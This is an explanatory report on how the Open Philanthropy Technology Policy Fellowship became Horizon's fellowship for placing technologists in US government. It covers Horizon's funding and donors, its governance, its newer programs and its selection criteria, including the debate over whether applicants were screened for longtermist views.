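# From the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship to the Horizon Fellowship: how a policy talent program is built and judged

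## What policy fellowships are and why Washington uses them

The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship trained people with knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology and paid them to work in US federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, announced it in 2021, and the first 15 fellows started in 2022. The team that ran it then became an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon), which has since offered the program as the Horizon Fellowship.

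- 2021: Open Philanthropy announces the fellowship and takes applications until September 15.
- 2022: Open Philanthropy awards the program $2,869,940, the first class starts work, and the team running it sets up Horizon.
- 2023: The second class, which Open Philanthropy had begun to recruit under the old name, starts its placements as Horizon fellows.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving.
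- 2027: Horizon's next cohort is due to train from January to March and start work in the summer, according to the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

A policy fellowship is a temporary full-time job in policy, usually for one or two years. An outside organization often pays the salary, while the host (the agency, congressional office or think tank where the fellow works) directs the daily work. Such programs are common in Washington because the host gets an extra worker without spending its own budget, and the fellow gets into a field that is hard to enter without policy experience or connections. Khan (2026), writing from inside TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, describes this barrier in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. The organization that runs the fellowship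 chooses the fellows, trains them and introduces them to hosts, so it has some say over which offices get experts on which subjects.

### Agencies, Congress and think tanks

Federal agencies such as the Departments of Commerce and State belong to the executive branch, which develops detailed policy under the laws Congress passes, then carries it out and enforces it. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the program page for the second round, lists an agency fellow's tasks as researching and analyzing technology, writing and editing policy documents, coordinating with other agencies, and briefing colleagues and leaders. Much of this work is negotiation, and the organizers wanted people with strong expertise who could also manage the social and bureaucratic dynamics between federal offices.

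Congress passes laws and oversees the agencies. Its staff fall into two groups that outsiders easily confuse. Personal office staff work for one member. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003) says their tasks include developing legislation, dealing with the press, answering mail and "casework", which means helping constituents deal with the government. According to the Gerontological Society of America, a legislative director follows the schedule and advises the member on issues, legislative assistants each cover particular subjects, and legislative correspondents draft letters about pending bills. A fellow's work is closest to a legislative assistant's: researching a technology question, explaining it to the member, drafting a bill, preparing for a hearing and finding allies in other offices.

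Committee staff work for a committee that drafts and reviews bills in one field, such as agriculture or the judiciary. They organize hearings, write reports and prepare markups, the sessions where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on. The work can be very detailed. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes how a House antitrust subcommittee investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook collected 1,287,997 documents and interviewed more than 240 people in 16 months.

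The placements listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) illustrate how work in a personal office differs from work on a committee. One fellow, in the personal office of Representative Matt Van Epps, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education. Another, on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, works on export controls and semiconductors. Career ladders in Congress are relatively short, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2012) notes, so a newcomer in either place may soon have real responsibility.

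Think tanks are research organizations outside government that publish analysis and try to inform policymakers. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, a profile of Horizon when it was a year old, lists the RAND Corporation and the Brookings Institution as examples of think tanks that host fellows. Junior fellows help with other people's research, organize workshops, take notes and write short articles. More experienced fellows may lead a research project, brief policymakers and publish reports. Think tank staff cannot sign regulations or introduce bills, so their work affects policy only if officials read it or ask for advice. Junior fellows can be placed only at think tanks, not in government.

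### The shortage of technical staff

In October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a staffer who worked only on AI, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* for the news site Transformer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had advertised what looked like the first such post, for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Moran said other offices have a designated person for AI questions, but that person also handles other issues.

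Moran's committee assignments help explain the decision. Technical knowledge in Congress usually comes from committee staff, who write briefings that personal staff adapt to their member's priorities. Moran does not sit on the committees that matter most for AI legislation, and Moran's one committee focused on technology, the select committee on China, cannot send a bill to the House floor. A member in that position who wants to write AI bills needs someone with technical knowledge in the office. Irwin's finding, however, excludes the Senate, the committees and any fellows paid by outside groups. Moran's new hire will also have the title of fellow, even if the office is doing the recruiting itself.

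The committees have less knowledge to pass down than they once did. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to a chart by Lenhart, a former TechCongress fellow, based on Congressional Research Service data. Most of the drop came between 1994 and 1995, when the number fell from 1,947 to 1,258. Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker after the Republicans won the House in 1994, had promised to cut committee staff by a third. Lenhart blames the thin staffing for shallow investigations and for bills that lobbyists heavily influence or even write.

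The same push for smaller government closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports for Congress in 23 years. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, from mid-2026, a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has partly taken its place, growing from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team gave Congress over 90 technical consultations in 2024. That help is useful, but it comes to fewer than two consultations a week for 535 members and all their committees. In November, Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that lawmakers from both parties had introduced yet another bill to bring the old office back.

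Nobody seems to publish a count of the technologists working in Congress or the agencies, so this report has to rely on partial figures like these.

Pay is the most familiar explanation for the shortage. In 2025, the median legislative assistant in a House member's office earned $80,110 and the median staff assistant $61,643, both in 2026 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service puts the median for a professional staff member on a committee higher, at $129,509. After inflation, median pay in members' offices rose by almost 18% for legislative assistants and about a third for staff assistants between 2016 and 2025. Committee professionals, by contrast, earned about 23% less than their counterparts in 2006.

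Even so, Congress could not possibly match the salaries and stock packages at AI companies, according to Transformer. Those companies also send their own people to explain the technology. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. A congressional office with no one who can question a company's briefing is likely to rely on it.

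Slow hiring is harder to document, but there is one sign of it from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run its own fellowship program since 1973. In a footnote to its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), AAAS notes that class size fluctuates in the first months of the year partly because waits for security clearances vary. When an outside organization pays a fellow's salary, the agency doesn't have to find the money, but a fellow who needs a clearance still has to wait for one.

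The shortage in federal agencies is now partly a matter of choice. APS News (2026) reported from government personnel data that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% from 2024 to 2025, more than the 8% drop over the whole period from 1998 to 2024. Physical scientists are only a rough stand-in for people who know AI or biology, but the White House wanted a smaller workforce and pressed staff across the government to leave. The administration also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, which for decades was the government's own route for future civil service leaders (Fortune, *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows*, 2025). Privately paid fellows also fit easily into the House, which relies increasingly on temporary staff. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, drawing on nearly a decade of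 House spending records, finds that permanent entry-level jobs have gradually declined while offices have hired many more interns and other non-permanent staff.

### The programs it copied

When it announced the fellowship in 2021, Open Philanthropy pointed readers to several older programs as partial analogues. Two of them matter most here.

AAAS began its Science & Technology Policy Fellowships in 1973 with seven fellows on Capitol Hill. The program places scientists with doctorates, and engineers with a master's degree and long experience, in government for a year. The 2025-26 class had 148 fellows, with 102 in the executive branch, 38 in Congress and 8 elsewhere. Six of those in Congress belonged to a special group of AI experts. AAAS STPF Alumni's *Who We Are* gives an outdated figure of more than 250 fellows a year. AAAS does not explain in its release why the 2025-26 class was smaller.

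TechCongress is younger and much smaller. Travis Moore founded it in 2015 after six years on the staff of a Democratic House member, where Moore felt "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up", according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). *Announcing Our 2021 Congressional Innovation Fellows* introduced a class of six, alongside a separate program for people earlier in their careers. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since it began. Fellows go in equal numbers to Democratic and Republican offices, where they help write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings (TechCongress, 2026). By its count, 35 former fellows had become full-time congressional staffers by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of everyone it had placed.

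These numbers are small relative to the shortage. The latest AAAS and TechCongress classes together placed 53 people in Congress, about one for every twenty House committee jobs that disappeared between 1992 and 2023. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that privately funded fellowships are broadly a good thing, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he also asked why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Lenhart, who came to Congress through a fellowship, also wants Congress to rebuild its professional staff. Kosar's hope and Lenhart's remedy partly depend on each other, because fellows can stay only if there are permanent jobs for them.

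Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that its fellows' experience would closely resemble that of AAAS and TechCongress fellows, with individual training, help finding a placement and events for the whole class. It named two differences. The new program had a think tank track, while the other two placed people only in government, and it especially wanted fellows who shared its interest in the long-term effects of a few technologies, above all AI and biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens, whether natural or engineered). Other fellowships already placed people in think tanks, with Scoville placing junior people and the Council on Foreign Relations more senior ones, and AAAS has since started a pilot that includes think tanks. The narrow choice of subjects, which came from the funder, was more distinctive.

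### The funder and its ideas

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays many of them. Their fortune supplies most of the money. Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy notes.

Effective altruism is a movement whose followers try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many also choose their careers this way. Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on the movement's online forum, where it could expect to find such people.

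Longtermism, a view with many supporters in that movement, holds that improving the long-run future, including by preventing catastrophes, is a key moral priority. Longtermists often worry about advanced AI and engineered pandemics because either might do harm that humanity never recovers from. In 2021 Open Philanthropy said the fellowship should help grow the community of people working where US policy overlaps with its "longtermism-motivated work". In its call for the 2027 cohort, as reposted by Binghamton University, Horizon invites people who want to work on the hardest problems in emerging technology policy and does not mention longtermism.

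## Starting the program inside a funder, then making it independent

The fellowship began with a hiring problem at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, worked at OpenAI in 2018 and joined CSET in 2019, according to The Org's *Remco Zwetsloot*. At CSET he led research on how the United States, especially its government, could get more AI scientists and engineers, and he helped hire CSET's staff.

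Many candidates who knew the technology well had never worked in policy, so hiring them was risky. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical candidates and connect them with others, but "there were so few programs I could send them to". AAAS and TechCongress did not place fellows in think tanks like CSET.

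CSET also introduced Zwetsloot to Open Philanthropy, which was willing to fund a fellowship as a trial. Open Philanthropy paid for nearly all of CSET's work, giving $55 million before the center opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

### Deciding who should run it

A funder that wants more technologists in government can pay an existing program to take more fellows, run a new program itself, or incubate one, which means giving a new team money and a legal home until it can operate on its own.

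Paying an existing program is the quickest of these options because the program already has staff, training and contacts in government. But the funder has to accept someone else's goals or negotiate over them. Open Philanthropy would have had to ask AAAS or TechCongress to change quite a lot to fit the subjects and placements it had in mind.

Running the program in-house solves that problem but takes a great deal of staff time. In August 2021, someone on the effective altruism forum asked Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy program officer responsible for the fellowship, whether there would be more rounds. He replied that Open Philanthropy expected to want more fellowships of this kind, but was unsure whether there would be enough suitable applicants and even less sure about finding people to run such "time-intensive programs". He said that if the program did not return, the most likely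 reason would be a lack of staff.

Open Philanthropy lacked people with particular skills more than it lacked staff in general. The people running the program had to know both the Washington policy world and Open Philanthropy's priorities. Few people knew both, so a bigger budget would not have fixed the shortage quickly.

Incubation suited both sides. Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and did not have a 501(c)(3), the legal status that lets a US charity receive tax-deductible gifts. Open Philanthropy had the legal status and the money but not the staff. If the trial failed, there would be no organization to close. If it worked, the people who had learned to run it would have a permanent place to work and would not leave after one round, as contractors might. The drawback was that the program would carry the funder's name during its first year, and critics would remember the connection.

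A funder can also combine these approaches. In 2023, within two years of the first class, Horizon helped pay for two of the programs it had copied. It gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which is based on tax filings. It also gave $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy nonprofit, as a "fellowship grant".

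For another funder facing this choice, the most important question is probably whether someone capable already wants to run the program, as Zwetsloot did for Open Philanthropy. Without such a person, an existing program looks safer, even if its goals fit less well.

### From trial to separate organization

In 2021 Zwetsloot's team worked for Open Philanthropy as consultants. The forum thread describes them as the project team "helping OP run the fellowship". They answered some of the applicants' questions from a shared fellowship account.

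Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class, which Good Ventures dates to January 2022. The total includes separate grants to the fellows and to some of their host organizations, rather than one grant to a fellowship organization, as well as other costs of running the program. Ten of the 15 fellows went to think tanks, including one to CSET, and five went to Congress or federal agencies.

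Later that year the team set up Horizon as a legal entity. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a copy of the nonprofit's tax data, shows that its only employees in 2022 were its co-founders, Zwetsloot and Joan Gass, who each earned $33,750. That is almost exactly a quarter of what each earned in 2023, so they probably went on the payroll in the autumn. Horizon spent $222,005 in all of 2022, mostly on screening applicants for the next class. The first class cost far more, but Open Philanthropy's grants covered it, so most of the cost never appears in Horizon's accounts.

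Horizon then received what Zwetsloot calls launch grants. By December 31, 2022, it had $11.8 million in the bank, enough for nearly three years at its 2023 rate of spending. It could now hire staff and pay fellows directly, and by the end of 2023 it had 11 employees.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that one fellowship cycle had made it clear that policy organizations wanted such people and that there were enough good candidates. Horizon received its launch funding before the first class had finished its placements, so the case for a permanent organization rested on demand from applicants and hosts. It was too early to know how many fellows would stay in policy or how useful their work would be.

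Zwetsloot says the last step, finding other donors, was part of the plan. Open Philanthropy would be one of several funders, and Horizon would have to raise money from a wide range of donors to last.

### How independent the trial was

Politico wrote in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle the next month that he "ran the project independently", that the relationship had been hands-off from the beginning, and that "the plan was always to launch a separate organization". Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, told Politico that the team had worked as consultants until they could set up their own legal entity, and that even during that period Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in ...".

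Open Philanthropy's writing from 2021 supports parts of both accounts. The forum thread describes "a new fellowship program run by Open Philanthropy", and in it Muehlhauser answers the questions about the program's vision. Open Philanthropy asked applicants how their plans fitted its goals. It also wanted staff who knew its priorities, which suggests that it cared a good deal about who was making the decisions. But the thread also mentions a separate project team, which fits Levine's description of who did the daily work.

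The thread does not mention a plan to separate the program from Open Philanthropy. When Muehlhauser discussed future rounds, he wrote about whether Open Philanthropy would run or fund them, and about possibly funding someone else to run a program in another country, most likely the UK. This doesn't contradict Zwetsloot, since people often keep such plans private until they are firm, but the evidence that separation was always the plan is Zwetsloot's own statement from two years later.

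Politico's phrase seems to fairly describe where the money, the name and the first legal home came from. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that Open Philanthropy staff picked the fellows, because Levine denies that and the article contains no evidence of it. Funders can also influence a program by deciding its purpose, and Open Philanthropy clearly did that in 2021.

### Income, spending and donors

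US nonprofits report their finances each year on a public tax return called Form 990. Horizon's first three returns, republished by Siviq and by Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, show that it received large gifts in the first and third years, while its spending was much steadier.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11,937,990 | $4,351,283 | $13,091,933 |
| Investment income included in revenue | $0 | $418,903 | $532,264 |
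| Spending | $222,005 | $4,214,849 | $5,243,974 |
| Surplus | $11,715,985 | $136,434 | $7,847,959 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $11,715,985 | $11,876,590 | $19,945,170 |

At the end of 2024, Horizon had enough in reserve to cover almost four years of spending at that year's rate, so it could afford to lose a donor or turn one down. The Chronicle reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. That figure doesn't match Horizon's spending for 2022 or 2023, so it presumably covers a different twelve months.

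Grantable lists gifts of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023 and $6,451,344 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022, but neither fits the table. The Good Ventures gift is nearly three times Horizon's total revenue for 2023, and the two gifts together are far more than its revenue for 2022.

The Good Ventures gift of $11,837,990 should be dated to 2022. Together with the $100,000 that Grantable lists from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a related organization, it exactly equals Horizon's 2022 revenue of $11,937,990. Another line in the 2022 return confirms the date. To show that it has broad public support, a charity must calculate how much each large private donor gave beyond 2% of its total support. Horizon reported an excess of $11,599,230, exactly what a single gift of $11,837,990 would produce. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows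 in key government offices, secured influence* also dates the gift to 2023, but Horizon already had the cash in 2022.

That leaves no room for the Silicon Valley gift in 2022. Some of it could have arrived later, since the named gifts Grantable lists for 2023 account for only $140,000 of the $3.9 million in contributions. But even if all the unexplained contributions from 2023 and 2024 came from that foundation, they would total only about $4.8 million, so at least $1.6 million of the listed gift is missing from Horizon's reported revenue. The database may have the wrong amount or recipient, or it may include money that Horizon never recorded as its own income. Either way, Grantable's total of $30.1 million in grants overstates what Horizon received.

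The 2024 gifts are consistent with Horizon's reported revenue, but their original donors are harder to identify. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7,527,232 and the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program gave $3,398,603. Both manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let people give money to a charity, take the tax deduction and later recommend where the money should go. The tax records list the charity that holds the account, not the person who recommended the gift. Including $300,000 from Daffy, a smaller fund, donor-advised funds supplied about 89% of the contributions Horizon received that year.

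Some of Horizon's donors have no obvious tie to Open Philanthropy. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation gave $75,000 in 2024, and the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $25,000 over two years. The Chronicle also named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which is missing from Grantable's list and may have given through a donor-advised fund. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. It takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

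Horizon does not publish how much of its money now comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked about the share in 2023. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund supplied all of Horizon's income in 2022 and about 42% of its contributions from 2022 to 2024. Other named donors, excluding donor-advised funds, gave less than 2%. The remaining 56% or so came through donor-advised funds or from sources that Grantable does not identify, and some of it could also have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. The returns therefore fit equally well with a wide donor base or a few very rich people supplying almost everything. Horizon could settle this by publishing the share.

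### Board and advisers

Horizon's first board had three voting members in 2022: Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, a CSET colleague who also sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Only one of the three counted as independent. Toner left Horizon's board in November 2023, according to Charity Navigator, a site that rates nonprofits. The 2024 return lists four unpaid people alongside the founders: Josh Wentzel as secretary, and Nick Allardice, Caroline Mehl and Andrew Weber as directors. Each gives about an hour a week.

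That arrangement is healthier than a board on which two of the three members are the paid managers. The founders' pay had meanwhile risen from $135,692 each in 2023 to $175,000. They now share the title of co-executive director.

Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later became head of the RAND Corporation, once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows and received grants from Open Philanthropy, so the same few organizations appear as funder, adviser and host. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it makes Horizon's independence harder for outsiders to judge.

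Cause IQ also lists Michael Kratsios as a "board member". President Trump later picked Kratsios to direct the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so a seat on Horizon's governing board would be significant. But the evidence suggests he did not hold one. He was not on the 2022 board and is not among the people Grantable lists from the 2024 return. Charity Navigator's extract from the 2023 return doesn't include him either, although it shows only five people.

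The best evidence is the disclosure that Kratsios had to make before taking the White House job, which ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* reproduces. It covers paid and unpaid positions and lists a board seat at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, from May 2023 to January 2025, but it does not list Horizon. However, the form's instructions, from the US Office of Government Ethics (OGE), exempt unpaid seats on a nonprofit's advisory board if the adviser has no director's duties and does not work as an employee. So Kratsios may have been an adviser whom Cause IQ listed as a director. Neither Cause IQ nor any of the other records gives dates for the role.

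### What Horizon added after independence

In 2023 Zwetsloot said that fellowships were too small to meet the needs of either the candidates or the government. The fellowship's popularity has made that more obvious. Its latest round drew well over 1,000 applications, according to Horizon's early 2026 job notice, *Program Director (Talent)*. Almost all of those people need another way into policy. The new director's duties include looking out for applicants who would suit a different Horizon program from the one they applied to.

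The widest-reaching addition is emergingtechpolicy.org, a free guide to policy careers that Horizon launched in November 2023. It had reached more than 150,000 users by early 2026. That number can't be compared with the others here, because visiting a website is a very weak sign of a career change.

Horizon also gives individual career advice and finds candidates for particular jobs. This headhunting helps offices that have a vacancy and need someone with specialized experience rather than a fellow in training. Horizon says its events, advising and headhunting have together supported more than 1,000 people and led to "many dozens" of job changes, but it does not give separate figures for headhunting.

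Short workshops are for people still deciding whether policy suits them. An early one, held with Brown University's Pandemic Center, brought students and professionals interested in biosecurity to Washington for a weekend. In August 2026 Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation held a three-day workshop on AI policy, advertised in the University of Wisconsin La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) lists subjects ranging from export controls and cybersecurity to jobs, free speech and child protection. Participants also meet hiring managers, and many past participants have gone on to other programs at the two organizations. Horizon planned at least three or four rounds of workshops for 2026.

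The Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025, offers more help over a longer period. It is part-time and remote, and has no minimum education or experience requirements. According to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), the current program runs for nine months and includes a mentor, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers. Optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks. After that, most participants need less than two hours a week.

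Participants can also apply for grants of up to $100,000. The money can pay for a course, a move to Washington for a particular job, or living costs during an unpaid or badly paid policy role. Examples in the call include a professional who needs support for 3 to 12 months while changing careers and a final-year student who might need a few months of internship funding. The Accelerator therefore reaches people who cannot commit to, or are not ready for, a one- or two-year placement, and people who could not otherwise afford to take a low-paid first job.

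The Career Accelerator is still fairly small. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and Horizon had approved 15 grants by early 2026, according to Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. In that notice, Horizon set a target of 100 to 150 participants a year and at least $1 million in grants. At $1 million, the average would be about $6,700 to $10,000 per participant, so very few people could receive close to the maximum grant. Horizon's plans also seem to have been unsettled. This notice listed a goal of three or four cohorts a year, while the notice for the talent director, which had the same deadline, listed two expected rounds in 2026.

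Horizon launched the AI Policy Leadership Network shortly before those notices appeared and planned a second round for 2026. The name suggests that it is for more senior people than the Accelerator, but the notices do not describe its members or give their number. A reported expansion to state-level fellowships in Texas is unconfirmed. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a machine-written summary, mentions it, but Horizon's list of programs for 2026 does not include a state program.

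The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, the newest program, departs furthest from the original idea. While the regular fellowship helps people move into policy, this one looks for people who can be useful in an executive branch office from their first day, and it welcomes those who have worked in government. Applications opened in mid-2026, after the latest AI models drew attention to security risks and agencies said they lacked staff who understood them. Fellows work full-time on AI security and start as soon as possible.

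Ogar (2026) reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* that most fellows need two to six or more years of relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically have 10 to 15 or more years of experience, with salaries starting at $250,000. All fellows must be US citizens. Horizon prefers people who have or once had a security clearance because they can start sooner. It did not announce how many fellows it would take.

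These salaries are hard to reconcile with Zwetsloot's 2023 argument that a fellowship should not pay so much that it attracts people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. His argument makes sense for a program meant to start long careers in public service. If the aim is to get a cybersecurity expert into an agency within weeks, Horizon may care less about what that person does two years later. But an agency that comes to depend on a $250,000 fellow will probably struggle to keep that person when Horizon stops paying.

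## Choosing the fellows

A fellowship that aims to start public careers needs people who know a technology, will do well in an office someone else runs, and will accept government pay afterwards. Technical knowledge is the easiest to check, because applicants can show degrees, papers and past jobs. Selectors have to predict the other two. A gifted AI researcher may hate writing one-page memos for a busy boss, or may enjoy a year in Washington and then return to a company that pays far more. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon, which wants its fellows to stay in public service, has to choose people who would accept government salaries for years.

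### Fit over knowledge

In 2021 Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with the right level of seniority, "sufficient alignment" with its longtermist interests and priorities, evidence of fit for applied policy work, and some expertise or experience relevant to emerging technology.

The organizers used "fit" mostly to mean communication and teamwork skills. Policy staff write for and talk to many groups, and they often have to work with people they disagree with. The organizers expected to give these skills more weight than knowledge. In their experience, newcomers could fairly easily learn how congressional committees work or which agency is responsible for what, and the program would teach this. Personality and communication skills are harder to change. Earlier policy work counted mainly as a sign of fit, and applicants without any could show fit in other ways.

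This reasoning works well for knowledge of government but less well for knowledge of AI or biology, which nobody can pick up in a few weeks of evening classes. The organizers set a loose standard for technical knowledge too. They told applicants that "technology expertise" means something looser in Washington than in San Francisco, and that a job in health technology could count as relevant to AI or biosecurity. For junior fellows, a few classes or a term paper might be enough. A fellow with that background can still help an office that has no one on the subject, but may struggle to challenge an AI company's engineers.

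The requirements also differed by track. Open Philanthropy published these profiles for the first class:

| Placement | Experience | Degree | Other qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive branch | Several years of professional work | Graduate degree strongly preferred | Can work in or lead teams and build consensus |
| Congress | Several years of professional work | Graduate degree preferred | Likes building coalitions and handling several issues at once |
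| Think tank | Several years of research and writing | PhD or equivalent strongly preferred | Finishes projects independently and explains them to non-experts |
| Think tank, junior | Some research or program support strongly preferred | Recent bachelor's or master's | Strong analysis, writing and organizing |

The degree requirements partly reflected what hosts wanted. When asked how strict the rule for junior fellows was, the organizers said it existed mainly because hosts tend to value traditional credentials. If a promising applicant had no degree, the organizers might ask think tanks whether that would rule the person out. A fellowship has to select people its hosts will accept, so its criteria reflect some of the hosts' preferences, even ones it doesn't share.

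Horizon has kept much of this approach. In the call for the 2027 cohort, reposted by Binghamton University, Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials. Applicants can show expertise through coursework, jobs, research, policy writing or "deep self-study", and past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers. The 2021 and 2022 calls especially encouraged women and people of color to apply, while the 2027 call welcomes people from diverse professional backgrounds.

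### From written answers to a paid work test

Applicants in 2021 sent a CV, usually a transcript, and three pieces of writing:

- A personal statement of up to 700 words on what they wanted from the fellowship, why they were a good fit, and their interest in policy and in their chosen field.
- An essay of up to 500 words proposing one specific policy on AI, biosecurity or a related technology that the US government should pursue, and explaining why it would help.
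- A statement of up to 200 words on how their interests and plans "align with Open Philanthropy's goals" concerning the effects of technology on society.

Think tank applicants also had to send a writing sample. Outside advisers, whom the call did not name, helped evaluate the applications.

The policy essay is a good test because applicants must turn what they know into something a government could do, in about a page. It also reveals a lot about their views. Someone who proposes licenses for AI developers probably has different priorities from someone who proposes faster permits for data centers, and a grader will notice the difference even if it doesn't count toward the score.

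For the second round, Open Philanthropy kept the essay but replaced the two statements with short questions about motivation and experience. Applicants in those early rounds could express interest in several tracks and choose one near the end.

Applicants for 2027 apply to one track. They answer written questions, do interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test, a sample task that resembles the job. The deadline was August 30, 2026, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to make most offers by the end of November. The reference checks may be new, since Horizon's notice for the previous round listed the other three steps but not references. They would be a useful addition because a former manager, unlike an interviewer, has seen how an applicant takes criticism or handles a dull task.

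Horizon also sorts applicants by experience. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. Regular fellows have at least three years of relevant work or a PhD. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added for 2027, typically have at least 12 years of experience, including extensive leadership, and may run projects or advise senior officials. Someone with a PhD who has never had an office job can therefore qualify for a placement in Congress or an agency, and the work test and references matter most for those applicants.

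Staff and contractors grade the applications. In early 2026, Horizon sought a talent director to train them to score consistently and to lead the meetings that decide who gets in. The job notice lists the qualities to assess as interest in policy work, written and spoken communication, expertise in emerging technology, and fit for different roles. This list is close to the 2021 one without the alignment criterion.

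Horizon does not appear to publish an acceptance rate, but its job notices allow a rough estimate. The 2026 round drew well over 1,000 applications for a class of 35 fellows, Horizon's largest yet, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). So fewer than 3.5% of applicants became fellows. The share who received offers may have been slightly higher, since some people probably declined. There is no comparable application count for the first class of 15.

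A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the fellows are exceptional, because Horizon urges people who are unsure about their qualifications to apply. This brings in good candidates who would have ruled themselves out, but also many weak ones. Horizon's statement in the same notice about what limits the program is more telling. It says the biggest limit on expanding the fellowship is staff capacity, not a lack of good applicants. If that is right, Horizon now rejects some people it would be glad to place.

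### Whether the program screened for views

In 2021 Open Philanthropy listed alignment with its longtermist priorities as a selection criterion and required every applicant to write about it.

Open Philanthropy set a looser standard in the formal call for applicants than in the announcement. The call was for people with "an interest in, experience with, or expertise relevant to" the long-term effects of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. A biologist with relevant expertise and no sympathy for longtermism could meet that standard. Open Philanthropy used the same wording for the second round.

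Open Philanthropy gave more detail in a document last updated in August 2022, which Politico quotes in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". But it added that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

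By October 2023, Horizon and Open Philanthropy had taken a firmer public position. Their spokespeople told Politico that neither group screened potential fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and Zwetsloot said the fellows held diverse views on whether AI threatens human existence. The language from August 2022 no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the fellowship. Two years later, the Washington Examiner reported more broadly that Horizon denied screening for ideological alignment, though the paper may have been paraphrasing Zwetsloot's 2023 comments. In its own statement to the paper, Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum".

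These statements are easier to reconcile for 2022 than for 2021. Preferring people who are interested in catastrophic risks from AI is different from testing their beliefs, because a person can study those risks and conclude that they are small. Longtermism, however, is a view about what matters most, so Open Philanthropy was asking for more than interest in a topic when it asked applicants to align with longtermist priorities. A skeptic could still have been accepted, but only after explaining in writing how their plans suited a funder they disagreed with.

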